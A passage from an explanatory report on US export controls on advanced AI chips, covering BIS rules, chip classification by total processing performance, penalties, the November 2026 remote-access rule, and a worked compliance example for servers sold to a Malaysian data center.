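# The complexity and enforceability of US export controls on AI chips

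## How US export controls on AI chips work

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that restrict who abroad may buy, receive or use the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence. Developers train and run AI models on large clusters of these processors, and American companies such as Nvidia and AMD sell the leading ones. The controls date from October 7, 2022, and China is their main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency in the Commerce Department, writes the rules, issues licenses and investigates breaches. The chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a much larger body of rules on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications.

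### Why the United States controls chips

The official reason for the controls is military. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest chip rule (the November 2026 rule), lists what BIS fears from a rival with enough computing power: better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI" because an executive order changed the official term, but the meaning is the same.

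Export controls on chips are a practical way to apply pressure because so few countries can make the best ones. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the 2022 controls to China's dependence on a supply chain held by the United States and a few allies. Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, had said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI.

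Officials have not held to that aim consistently. In January 2026 BIS opened a path for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip somewhat less capable than the company's best. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that the government had not settled whether it wanted to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions under which it grows. Without a settled objective, it is hard to say how much evasion would count as failure.

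### Who does what

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An older statute had expired in 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept the EAR in force by renewing emergency powers annually. ECRA gave the Commerce Department standing authority to list items, require licenses for them, conduct inspections, issue subpoenas, seize goods and make arrests. It also exempted BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule takes effect, which is one reason the chip rules can change overnight.

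Four departments share the licensing work. *Modernizing Export Controls* (Wolf, 2018), testimony to a House committee by a lawyer who ran the policy side of the system from 2010 to 2017, describes how they divide it. The Defense Department has the main responsibility for identifying militarily important technologies. The State Department assesses foreign policy concerns and negotiates matching controls with other supplier countries. The Energy Department contributes mostly on nuclear matters. The Commerce Department's BIS turns their advice into rules and license decisions, and has to settle disagreements.

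The White House can depart from this ordinary arrangement. In its press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. Neither is on Wolf's list of the agencies responsible for dual-use controls.

BIS and the Justice Department share enforcement. BIS has its own special agents and can impose civil penalties itself after offering the accused a hearing. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, often after BIS has worked on them with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

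### The four questions

Whether an export needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will use it for. An exporter has to check all four, because an item that needs no license under one test can need one under another.

BIS gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the relevant chip area in square millimeters, so that the controls also cover small chips that perform well for their size.

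The controls depend partly on where a chip is going. They are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

Whether an export needs a license also depends on who will receive it. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a license, which it usually refuses. Advanced chips also need a license if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to its data center in a third country. BIS can also tell a particular exporter, without publishing anything, that a particular sale needs a license. Wolf describes this as a way to control sales of otherwise ordinary goods to worrying buyers.

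An end-use control is a license requirement that depends on an item's planned use. The 2022 rules applied one to supercomputers in China, and the November 2026 rule applies another to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

If the answers trigger a control, the exporter needs either a license or a license exception. A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, which often determines the outcome. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case" review, the agencies weigh the facts. A license exception is a standing permission to export without applying, as long as the exporter meets its conditions. The exporter judges whether it meets them, at its own risk.

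The controls also apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. Shipping it from one foreign country to another, called a reexport, can require a license, as can transferring it between two parties within one foreign country. If a distributor in Singapore resells controlled servers to a buyer in China, the distributor needs a license, even if no American takes part in the sale.

American companies design many AI chips that are made in Taiwan and never enter the United States. Two rules bring such chips under US control. Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule can cover a foreign-made item that is the direct product of US technology or software, or of a plant built with them, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Since chip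 factories nearly everywhere rely on American tools and design software, this second rule gives BIS a claim over almost any advanced chip. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), counted its retention in the November 2026 rule as a major development.

### What the exporter knew

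Some violations don't require knowledge or intent. BIS can fine a company that ships a 3A090 chip to Beijing without a license, even if the company did so because a clerk misread the chip's classification.

Other controls apply only to a party with "knowledge", which the EAR defines more broadly than in everyday use. The definition covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. According to a compliance blog at NYU, this wording entered the EAR in 1996 and matches a definition in the foreign bribery statute, where it covers companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid asking about them.

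Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance applies the definition of knowledge through "red flags", suspicious facts that come to the exporter's attention. A seller who sees a red flag must look into the use, the user and the destination. Otherwise, the seller may rely on what the customer says without checking it, unless a specific rule requires a check. BIS added eight red flags in 2024. CSIS presents the knowledge standard itself as new that year, but the definition is much older. The rule's obvious weakness is that a smuggler with clean paperwork can avoid raising red flags, which leaves BIS with no case against an honest seller.

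ECRA reserves criminal punishment for a person who "willfully" breaks the rules, attempts or conspires to break them, or helps someone else break them. Courts generally read "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. To convict a broker who sent servers to Shenzhen, prosecutors therefore have to prove that the broker knew where the servers were going and knew that the law forbade it. They usually prove the second point with false invoices, relabeled boxes and messages about avoiding inspection.

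### What a breach costs

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for ECRA sets the civil fine at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have raised the flat amount to $374,474. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page has listed that figure since January 2025, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still listed it in August 2026.

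| Sanction | What the government must show | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | A violation | $374,474 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater |
| Civil loss of licenses or export privileges | A violation | No fixed limit in the statute |
| Temporary denial order | An imminent or ongoing violation | 180 days, renewable |
| Criminal fine and prison | A willful violation | $1 million per violation; 20 years for an individual |
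| Forfeiture | A criminal conviction | The goods, the proceeds and property used in the crime |
| Denial of export privileges after conviction | A conviction for a listed crime | 10 years |

A denial of export privileges can do more harm than a fine. It bars a person from taking part in any transaction under the EAR and makes it unlawful for anyone else to take part in such a transaction with them. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the person it targets.

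The flat amount hardly matters for chips, because twice the transaction value exceeds it on any shipment worth more than about $187,000. An unlawful sale of $10 million exposes the seller to a civil fine of up to $20 million. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee that the fines still neither punish nor deter enough, and compared ECRA's flat amount with the roughly $1.2 million available for arms exports. He was asking for a bigger budget at the same hearing, and his own best example shows that the multiple can produce a large fine. BIS had just settled with Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, for $252 million, the most the statute allowed. None of the three civil penalties he cited was for selling AI chips. The chip cases he mentioned were criminal cases against people accused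 of smuggling in Texas and Florida.

A bill in Congress would raise both the fixed maximum fine and the maximum based on transaction value. The Office of Congressman Keith Self gave the new maximum as $1.2 million or four times the transaction value in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). The multiple would matter more for chip sellers, since it would double the maximum fine on every large sale. The increase was still pending in September 2026, when CSIS published *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

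### The rules since 2022

CSIS writes of a "continuous churn of updates", and that was before the change of administration in 2025. The main steps are these:

- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips, to parts for supercomputers and to chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS resets the chip thresholds, adds performance density and extends the controls to 43 more countries, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17.
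- April 2024: BIS corrects and clarifies the October 2023 rules.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for the whole world, and a separate rule on the checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make on their customers.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 15, 2026: BIS moves sales to China of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
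- November 19, 2026: BIS restricts remote access to chips in foreign data centers, requires licenses for five more countries and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Complexity and enforceability

People who call these rules complex may have any of three different complaints in mind, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

One complaint is that the rules set too many conditions. To get case-by-case review for an H200 sale, an applicant must meet nine requirements for certifications and data. They cover, among other things, the chip's specifications, supply to American customers, testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and the buyer's screening of its own users.

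Another is vagueness. The same rule caps shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of what the seller ships to American customers, which anyone with the sales records can compute. But it also requires "sufficient" American supply and "rigorous" screening by the buyer, and careful lawyers could disagree about both. Wolf argued that unclear scope weakens compliance and scares companies away from lawful sales. The usual remedy is a definition or a number, which tends to bring more conditions. The November 2026 rule, for instance, defines a "significant" amount of computing power as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, and then needs further text on which data centers to add together.

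The third is how often the rules change. Even a short, clear rule can be hard to follow if it changed recently. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined to enforce it, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not tell whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied. BIS also wrote a rule extending its controls to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it in a November 2025 notice until November 9, 2026, with the option to extend the pause.

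Enforceability is the ability to detect, prove and punish a breach with a reasonable amount of money and effort. Complexity affects each of these differently. Vague terms mainly make breaches harder to prove, especially in criminal cases, because a defendant can claim to have honestly read the rule another way. Frequent changes to the rules create the same defense and add disputes over which version applied on the day of shipment. Extra conditions take up everyone's time, but they can also help prosecutors, because a false statement to the Commerce Department is itself a violation. The government can therefore prosecute someone for a false certificate even when it cannot trace the chip.

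A clear rule can still be hard to enforce. A bright-line rule depends on a plain fact, such as a number or a country, and takes little judgment to apply. The 50 percent cap is a bright line, and BIS can check it against a seller's records in the United States. A flat ban on resale to the Chinese military would be just as clear, but the evidence would be in China. As Tang and Tran point out, buyers there can redirect chips after import and hide behind shell companies, and American officials have little leverage to investigate.

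## What an exporter must decide for one shipment

Suppose that in December 2026 a server maker in California sells 100 servers to a data center operator in Malaysia. Each server holds eight Nvidia H100s, chips that AI developers have used widely since 2023. The operator rents its servers to several customers, including a software company in Singapore whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The Singapore company already rents 60 H100 servers from the operator and wants to rent 30 of the new ones. Everyone involved tells the truth, and no one plans to send any of the chips to China.

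The exporter still has to answer all four questions. The item and the destination are easy to determine here, but the buyer and the end use depend on facts about other companies, which the exporter has to ask for and often can't check.

### Step 1: classification

The exporter starts with the chip, because the thresholds apply to each chip and not to the server as a whole. The formula for total processing performance is:

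TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's highest theoretical rate of "multiply-accumulate" operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers normally count both in their datasheets already, so an exporter who starts from a datasheet figure should multiply it by the bit length and leave out the 2.

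Nvidia lists the server version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. The chip runs 16-bit operations at half that speed, so its TPP at 16 bits is almost exactly the same. The formula includes bit length because a chip runs faster on shorter numbers and would otherwise look more powerful than it is. If TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

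Performance density is simpler:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in modern processors, so it excludes the memory stacked beside the processor. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, and 15,832 divided by 814 is about 19.4.

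The exporter compares both numbers with the thresholds in 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set in October 2023. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets either of that paragraph's two tests.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
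| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100 exceeds the first threshold more than three times over, so it falls under 3A090.a regardless of its density. Density matters for weaker chips. A data center chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a die area of 400 square millimeters has a density of 7.5 and falls under 3A090.a. If the die area were 1,000 square millimeters, the density would be 3 and the chip would fall under 3A090.b. At 2,000 square millimeters, the density would be 1.5 and neither paragraph would apply.

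Since 2023, a license exception has let sellers ship data center chips in 3A090.b to China after notifying BIS and waiting for its answer. Data center chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, don't qualify.

The only judgment in classifying a chip is whether it is designed or marketed for data centers. If it isn't, and its TPP is below 4,800, it falls outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b, so the classification of a mid-range graphics card can depend on its advertising. The H100 meets neither condition, since its TPP is above 4,800 and Nvidia sells it for data centers.

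The exporter then classifies the server. A computer containing 3A090.a chips normally falls under 4A090, but a server with encryption features may fall under the list's encryption entries instead. BIS therefore added ".z" paragraphs, such as 5A992.z, to nine other ECCNs so that the chip controls apply whatever kind of product contains the chip. A clerk who sees "5A992" on a product sheet and misses the ".z" could mistake a restricted AI server for ordinary office equipment.

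Classification is therefore mostly a calculation from figures the manufacturer has. An exporter could take the wrong figure from Nvidia's datasheet, which gives the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second "with sparsity", a technique that skips zeros. TPP uses the dense figure, which is half as large. Using the sparse figure wouldn't change the H100's classification, but it would double every total in step 4.

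The exporter also needs the current text of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the 3A090 entry about four weeks after the original rule came out.

### Step 2: destination

Malaysia is not under a US arms embargo. Until November 2026, most sellers would have had no trouble with this step because BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

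Since November 19, a seller has needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", where chips declared for a buyer there end up somewhere else. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so the Malaysian operator would need a license to sell some of its servers to another Malaysian company.

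The five countries are in addition to older groups. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule also restored the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the AI Diffusion Rule had merged into its worldwide scheme. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face new license requirements, so the exporter should check the list again on the day of shipment.

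The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company could therefore equip its own data center in Malaysia without this license, while a Japanese or German competitor would need one to do the same.

The exclusion depends on reports being filed with BIS. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American-headquartered companies must file them monthly. Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file them. Because these accounts differ, an exporter would be unwise to assume that its customer is filing the reports.

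The seller may still need a license even if the buyer is American, because the exclusion covers only the requirement for these five countries, and the data center control in step 4 applies "wherever located". For example, the seller needs a license if the American company's Malaysian data center rents enough computing power to a Chinese company.

The destination is easy to determine because the exporter already has the delivery address. The only difficult cases are shipments already in transit when the rule took effect. A conditional 30-day clause protects some of them, so a seller may have to prove when the goods left.

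Our Malaysian operator is not American, so the exporter already knows that it needs a license. It still needs the remaining answers, because they determine what the application must disclose and which other controls apply. If the same servers were going to Germany, step 2 would not require a license, and whether the exporter needed one would depend entirely on steps 3 and 4.

In August 2026, the copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile required applicants to state the total TPP of each item, summed across all the chips. For 800 H100s, the total is 12,665,600. The same paragraph of the regulations referred to TPP allocations for individual countries, which were part of the now repealed AI Diffusion Rule, so the exporter has to check how much of the paragraph is still in force.

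### Step 3: the buyer and its ultimate parent

The exporter first checks the names of the operator and any resellers or freight companies in the deal against the Entity List, which is public. It also checks whether BIS has sent it a private notice about this buyer.

Next it has to find out where the operator and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. There are three possible results for a buyer in Malaysia:

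- A parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country means that the sale needs a license under the older headquarters rule.
- A parent in the United States brings in the exclusion from step 2.
- With a parent anywhere else, the exporter needs the ordinary license for Malaysia.

Suppose our operator belongs to a Malaysian holding company, which puts it in the third group. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, so a Hong Kong parent would put it in the first group.

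A big public company's headquarters is usually easy to identify. But another company might be registered in Singapore, managed from Beijing and owned through the Cayman Islands. The exporter then has to judge which place is the real headquarters, using documents that mostly come from the buyer.

The November 2026 rule also requires chip exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, covering any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This is broader than the test for whether a license is needed. If a fund in Shanghai owned 20 percent of the operator, the operator's ultimate parent would still be Malaysian, but the exporter would have to find the fund and consider whether it really controls the company. There is no numerical standard for "robust", and an exporter learns whether it did enough only if BIS investigates.

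A separate test may apply to shareholders who are on a US restricted list. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Long Awaited Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes a rule that extends restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owned 30 percent of the operator and another owned 25 percent, the exporter would have to treat the operator as restricted even though the operator itself was not listed.

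BIS suspended this rule in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end nine days before the new chip controls took effect. The exporter must find out whether BIS extended the suspension to know how closely to study the shareholders.

Where the Affiliates Rule applies, an exporter must get a license if it knows that a party to the sale has a listed owner but can't determine how much that owner holds. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* describes this as a new red flag. Elsewhere in the regulations, an exporter with an unanswered question has to judge for itself how suspicious to be. The license requirement is stricter, but it is easier to apply because it removes that judgment.

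Ownership percentages can be hard to get. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) reported that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership across the different US lists. It also warned that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may forbid sharing the data. Law firms have a reason to stress such problems because they sell advice on them, but the second problem is real. A Chinese shareholder could refuse to answer because Chinese law forbids it, and the exporter couldn't tell that refusal from an evasive one.

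### Step 4: end use

The tenant whose parent company is in Shenzhen isn't buying any servers, so it doesn't affect step 3. Until recently it would hardly have mattered, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export (Wiley, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*).

The November 2026 rule narrows that position with a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. A seller needs a license if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. The control covers chips under 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory sold separately), computers under 4A090, the related .z items, and associated software and technology.

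"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning here, but even without red flags, the exporter can't just take the customer's word, because this rule requires a check. The exporter has to ask the operator about its tenants, and if the operator refuses to answer, the exporter has reason to be suspicious.

The control applies to the data center as a whole, at least as BIS describes it. If the operator's existing machines already gave the tenant significant computing power, the exporter would need a license under this control for any further covered chips it sent to the data center, even if the operator had reserved all of them for a Malaysian bank.

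### Counting to 12,000,000

The limit for "significant" computing power is 12,000,000 TPP. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 H100s stay under the limit and the 758th exceeds it. If the chips ship in eight-chip servers, the 95th server exceeds the limit.

Our tenant already rents 60 servers and wants 30 more, which would bring the total to 90 servers, 720 chips and 11,399,040 TPP. That is under the threshold, with room for four more servers. An exporter that counted only the 30 new servers would reach the same conclusion but would miss two-thirds of the total.

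The faster the chips, the fewer it takes to reach the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. In its January 2026 rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) treated chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, more leniently than faster ones. It would take 572 chips with a TPP of 21,000 to exceed the limit. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of 36,000.

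Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is harder to classify because the company announced in January 2026 that the chip performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second when training models and 50,000 trillion when running them.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin, at the training speed | 140,000 | 86 |
| Rubin, at the higher speed | 200,000 | 61 |

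Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips. One rack has 10,080,000 TPP at the lower speed and 14,400,000 at the higher one, so whether a single rack is significant depends on which speed is used. The definition uses the highest theoretical speed without sparsity, and an exporter would need Nvidia to say which of its published speeds that is.

TPP measures how fast chips can compute, regardless of how long a customer uses them. A tenant that uses 700 H100s all year stays under the threshold, while one that uses 800 for a single week exceeds it despite getting less than 3 percent as much computing. The limit is therefore a rough guide to what a customer can achieve, but it is easier to check than a limit on total use, because the operator can count machines instead of keeping records of every job.

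BIS's description of the control also leaves it unclear whether several Chinese customers count together. The rule's summary refers to "companies" in D:5 countries, while its background section refers to "an entity". Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would each be well below the limit, but together they would have 12,665,600 TPP. A cautious exporter would use the combined total.

### Linked data centers

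The 12,000,000 can also be spread over several "linked" data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule treats data centers as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose our operator has a second site in southern Malaysia, where the same tenant rents six H100 servers. If the sites are separate, the tenant has 90 servers at one and six at the other, and neither group's TPP is over the threshold. If the sites are linked, the tenant has 96 servers, or 768 chips, and their combined 12,158,976 TPP is over the threshold. The exporter then needs a license under section 744.24 as well.

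The precise number therefore depends on a vague definition. Nearly every company with two data centers connects them somehow. Training one model across both sites surely makes them a unified whole, but copying backups from one to the other every night hardly does, even though it is replication. Most real arrangements fall between these two, and only the operator's engineers know the details, so the exporter has to ask its customer technical questions and judge the answers.

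Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese-headquartered customers separate from the rest. The firm also singles out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as issues for companies to raise in comments to BIS, which could still change either one. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

### Who the tenant is and what it runs

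The exporter has to repeat step 3 for the operator's tenants, but with less information, because it has no contract with them. The control also covers "direct or indirect" access, so the exporter can't assume that the tenant named in a rental agreement is the final user. One of our operator's other tenants might be a Thai cloud company that rents its share out again to a firm in Beijing. The operator may not know about that firm, and the exporter is even less likely to know.

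The control has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. If our tenant used all of its servers to recommend clothes, the exporter would not need a license under this control, however many servers there were, but it would still need the license for Malaysia.

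This is the hardest part of the rule to check. The same H100s can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day. Large recommenders also use many of the same methods as language models, so even an engineer looking at the program might be unsure how to classify it. The tenant knows what it runs, but the operator may see only how busy the machines are, and the exporter sees nothing. In practice an exporter would probably ask for a signed statement. The exporter still wouldn't know whether the statement was true, but investigators would have someone to accuse if it turned out to be false.

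If a tenant rents 1,000 H100s and uses 600 of them for recommendations, the other 400 are below the threshold. The exporter would want to know whether it may subtract the 600, and how it could show that the split stayed the same after delivery.

### Foreign-made servers

Our exporter ships from California, so its servers are subject to US rules. A manufacturer in Taiwan might try to rely on the de minimis allowance for American parts, which is 25 percent of a product's value for most destinations. A $10 million computer system with $2 million of American parts would be under that limit.

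That argument no longer works for data centers covered by the new control. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because a covered American item stays controlled even after someone builds it into a foreign product. A reseller can't use the allowance if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the prohibited use.

The change replaces a calculation with a judgment about what others in the supply chain knew. A manufacturer can work out the American share of a server's value from its own purchase records, though the work is tedious. To find out what others knew, it has to rely on what they tell it.

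### After the servers arrive

The exporter's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. If it checks properly and finds that the tenant has 90 servers at a single site, it has no reason to apply for a license under section 744.24. But the tenant could rent five more servers in March and reach 95.

The operator would then need a license before providing them. The EAR defines a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a transfer can happen without anyone moving a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security puts the duty on the owner or operator of the data center, or on any other party making the transfer, whether or not that party took part in the original sale.

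The operator therefore has to keep counting the tenant's machines for as long as it owns the chips, adding them up again whenever a contract grows or it links its sites. If a Chinese company bought one of the operator's Malaysian tenants, the tenant's ultimate parent would then be in China. As the control is worded, that seems to be enough to trigger it, even if the machines and the work stayed the same.

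None of these events involves a customs form or a new shipment. The operator has the best information at this stage, but it is outside the United States and may never have dealt with BIS. An exporter can require the operator by contract to report new tenants, but it can do little to check that the reports are complete.

### Services that already existed

Some data centers were already providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, their operators must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. Applying by that date isn't enough, because the 90 days include the time BIS takes to decide. BIS has said it will review these applications case by case.

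On November 19, our operator had only 60 servers rented to the tenant, plus six at the second site. Those 66 servers hold 528 chips, with a combined TPP of 8,359,296, so the deadline doesn't apply to the operator even if the sites are linked. If it had been renting out 100 servers, it would have had to seek a license for the service it was already selling, even if it bought nothing new.

An operator that continues without a license after the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would cut off its supply of new chips. That could be a much more serious threat to a company that buys chips every year than to one that has finished building.

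Morrison Foerster also objects that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. The firm sees a further issue in how the deadline interacts with the recommender exception. A data center that serves a Chinese shopping site has to decide before February whether to rely on the exception or apply for a license in case the exception doesn't apply.

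### The whole shipment

The exporter needs a license for Malaysia in any case. Whether it also needs one under the data center control depends on six servers at another site and on how the operator has connected its network.

| Step | Input | Who holds it | Type of test | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classification | Dense peak speed, bit length, die area, encryption features | Nvidia and the server maker | Calculation | Using the speed with sparsity, or missing a ".z" |
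| 2. Destination | Delivery country and current country list | Exporter and BIS | Plain fact | Using a list from before November 19, or claiming the US exclusion without the reports |
| 3. Buyer | Names on the restricted lists | BIS and other US agencies | Plain fact | Checking the buyer but not the reseller |
| 3. Buyer's owners | Headquarters, ultimate parent, shareholders | Buyer and foreign company registers | Judgment, with some calculation | Stopping at the first parent, or failing to add up listed shareholders |
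| 4. Volume | Chips available to Chinese-headquartered tenants | Operator | Calculation | Counting only the new servers |
| 4. Linked sites | Network design | Operator's engineers | Judgment | Treating each site separately |
| 4. Tenants | Tenants' parents and final users | Tenants and resellers | Judgment | Taking a reseller for the final user |
| 4. Recommender exception | Programs that the tenant runs | Tenant | Judgment | Accepting a label without asking about other uses |
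| After delivery | New contracts, new links, takeovers | Operator | All of step 4 again | Treating the check at the time of sale as final |

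## What the rules demand of companies

A big seller of chips or servers faces decisions like those in the Malaysian example every week, so a compliance department handles them. The department classifies products, checks the names in each sale against government lists and traces who owns the buyer. It also investigates warning signs and keeps records, normally for five years, so that BIS can check its work.

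No law requires a company to have such a department. Giovanna Cinelli, who had practiced national security law for 37 years, made this point in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024), presented to a commission that advises Congress on China. Cinelli noted that BIS's head of enforcement had nevertheless written that companies "must have proper compliance systems in place". Each company decides how much to spend on checks, and usually learns whether it spent enough only when something goes wrong.

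### Where the extra work comes from

More conditions mostly mean more certificates and records. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company that wants to sell H200s to China must certify, among other things, that the sale won't divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. Lawyers can't confirm this themselves, so they have to ask the people who plan production, get someone to sign the answer and keep the evidence.

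Vague terms in the rules add to the investigating that companies must do. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises sellers to check whether a data center has enough power, cooling and floor space for the chips it orders. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the Malaysian operator would need roughly a megawatt for its 100 new servers, before cooling. If the site had only 300 kilowatts to spare, that would be a red flag. The firm also suggests contractual rights to audit the customer, and logs of who used the machines and from where. But it adds that no single measure is always enough, and that leaving one out doesn't necessarily make the seller's checks inadequate. Neither this advice nor the regulations define when a compliance officer can stop checking.

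Frequent rule changes affect every compliance task, but they are worst for classification and screening because a company has already classified its whole catalog and screened its whole customer list. The 50 percent ownership rule was in force for only six weeks, from September 29 to November 9, 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The rule reached well beyond chips, and Parker Poe warned that companies would have to trace ownership even for routine software licenses and cloud contracts. A company that prepared promptly would have paid for that tracing just before BIS suspended the rule.

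### The errors BIS cites most often

According to Cinelli, BIS most often cites misclassified goods and failures to spot a sanctioned party in its civil cases, though she doesn't give counts. She attributes many of these errors to missing information.

An item is easiest to classify when it appears on the control list with its technical details. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a catch-all category, EAR99, which can cover anything from safety pins to software. A reseller may have no way to look up such an item unless the manufacturer has published its classification. EAR99 goods usually need no license, but they do if the buyer is under broad enough sanctions. BIS has brought a number of cases over sales to such buyers.

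Buyers are harder to check. Company records may be unavailable in the buyer's country, or the US government may withhold information to protect its intelligence sources. Cinelli concludes that a company can't prevent some of these errors. Her best evidence is the Energy Department's refusal in 2024 to list the senior foreign officials whose ties could disqualify a battery supplier. The department said the list would be incomplete and keep changing, and that it lacked the resources to check every company in the supply chain. Private companies face the same problem without an intelligence service to help them.

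Her diagnosis only partly fits AI chips. There are few advanced chip models, and their makers publish most of the figures an exporter needs, so honest sellers should rarely misclassify them. The bigger risk is failing to identify the real buyer, because a company formed last month won't be on any list, however carefully the seller checks.

### Three rules in 18 months

Cinelli's main case study is the series of rules BIS issued in October 2022, October 2023 and April 2024. The first rule created new ECCNs, limited the help Americans could give to advanced chipmaking in China, and required companies to find out what Chinese factories were making. Companies complained in their comments that the rule was vague and hard to put into practice.

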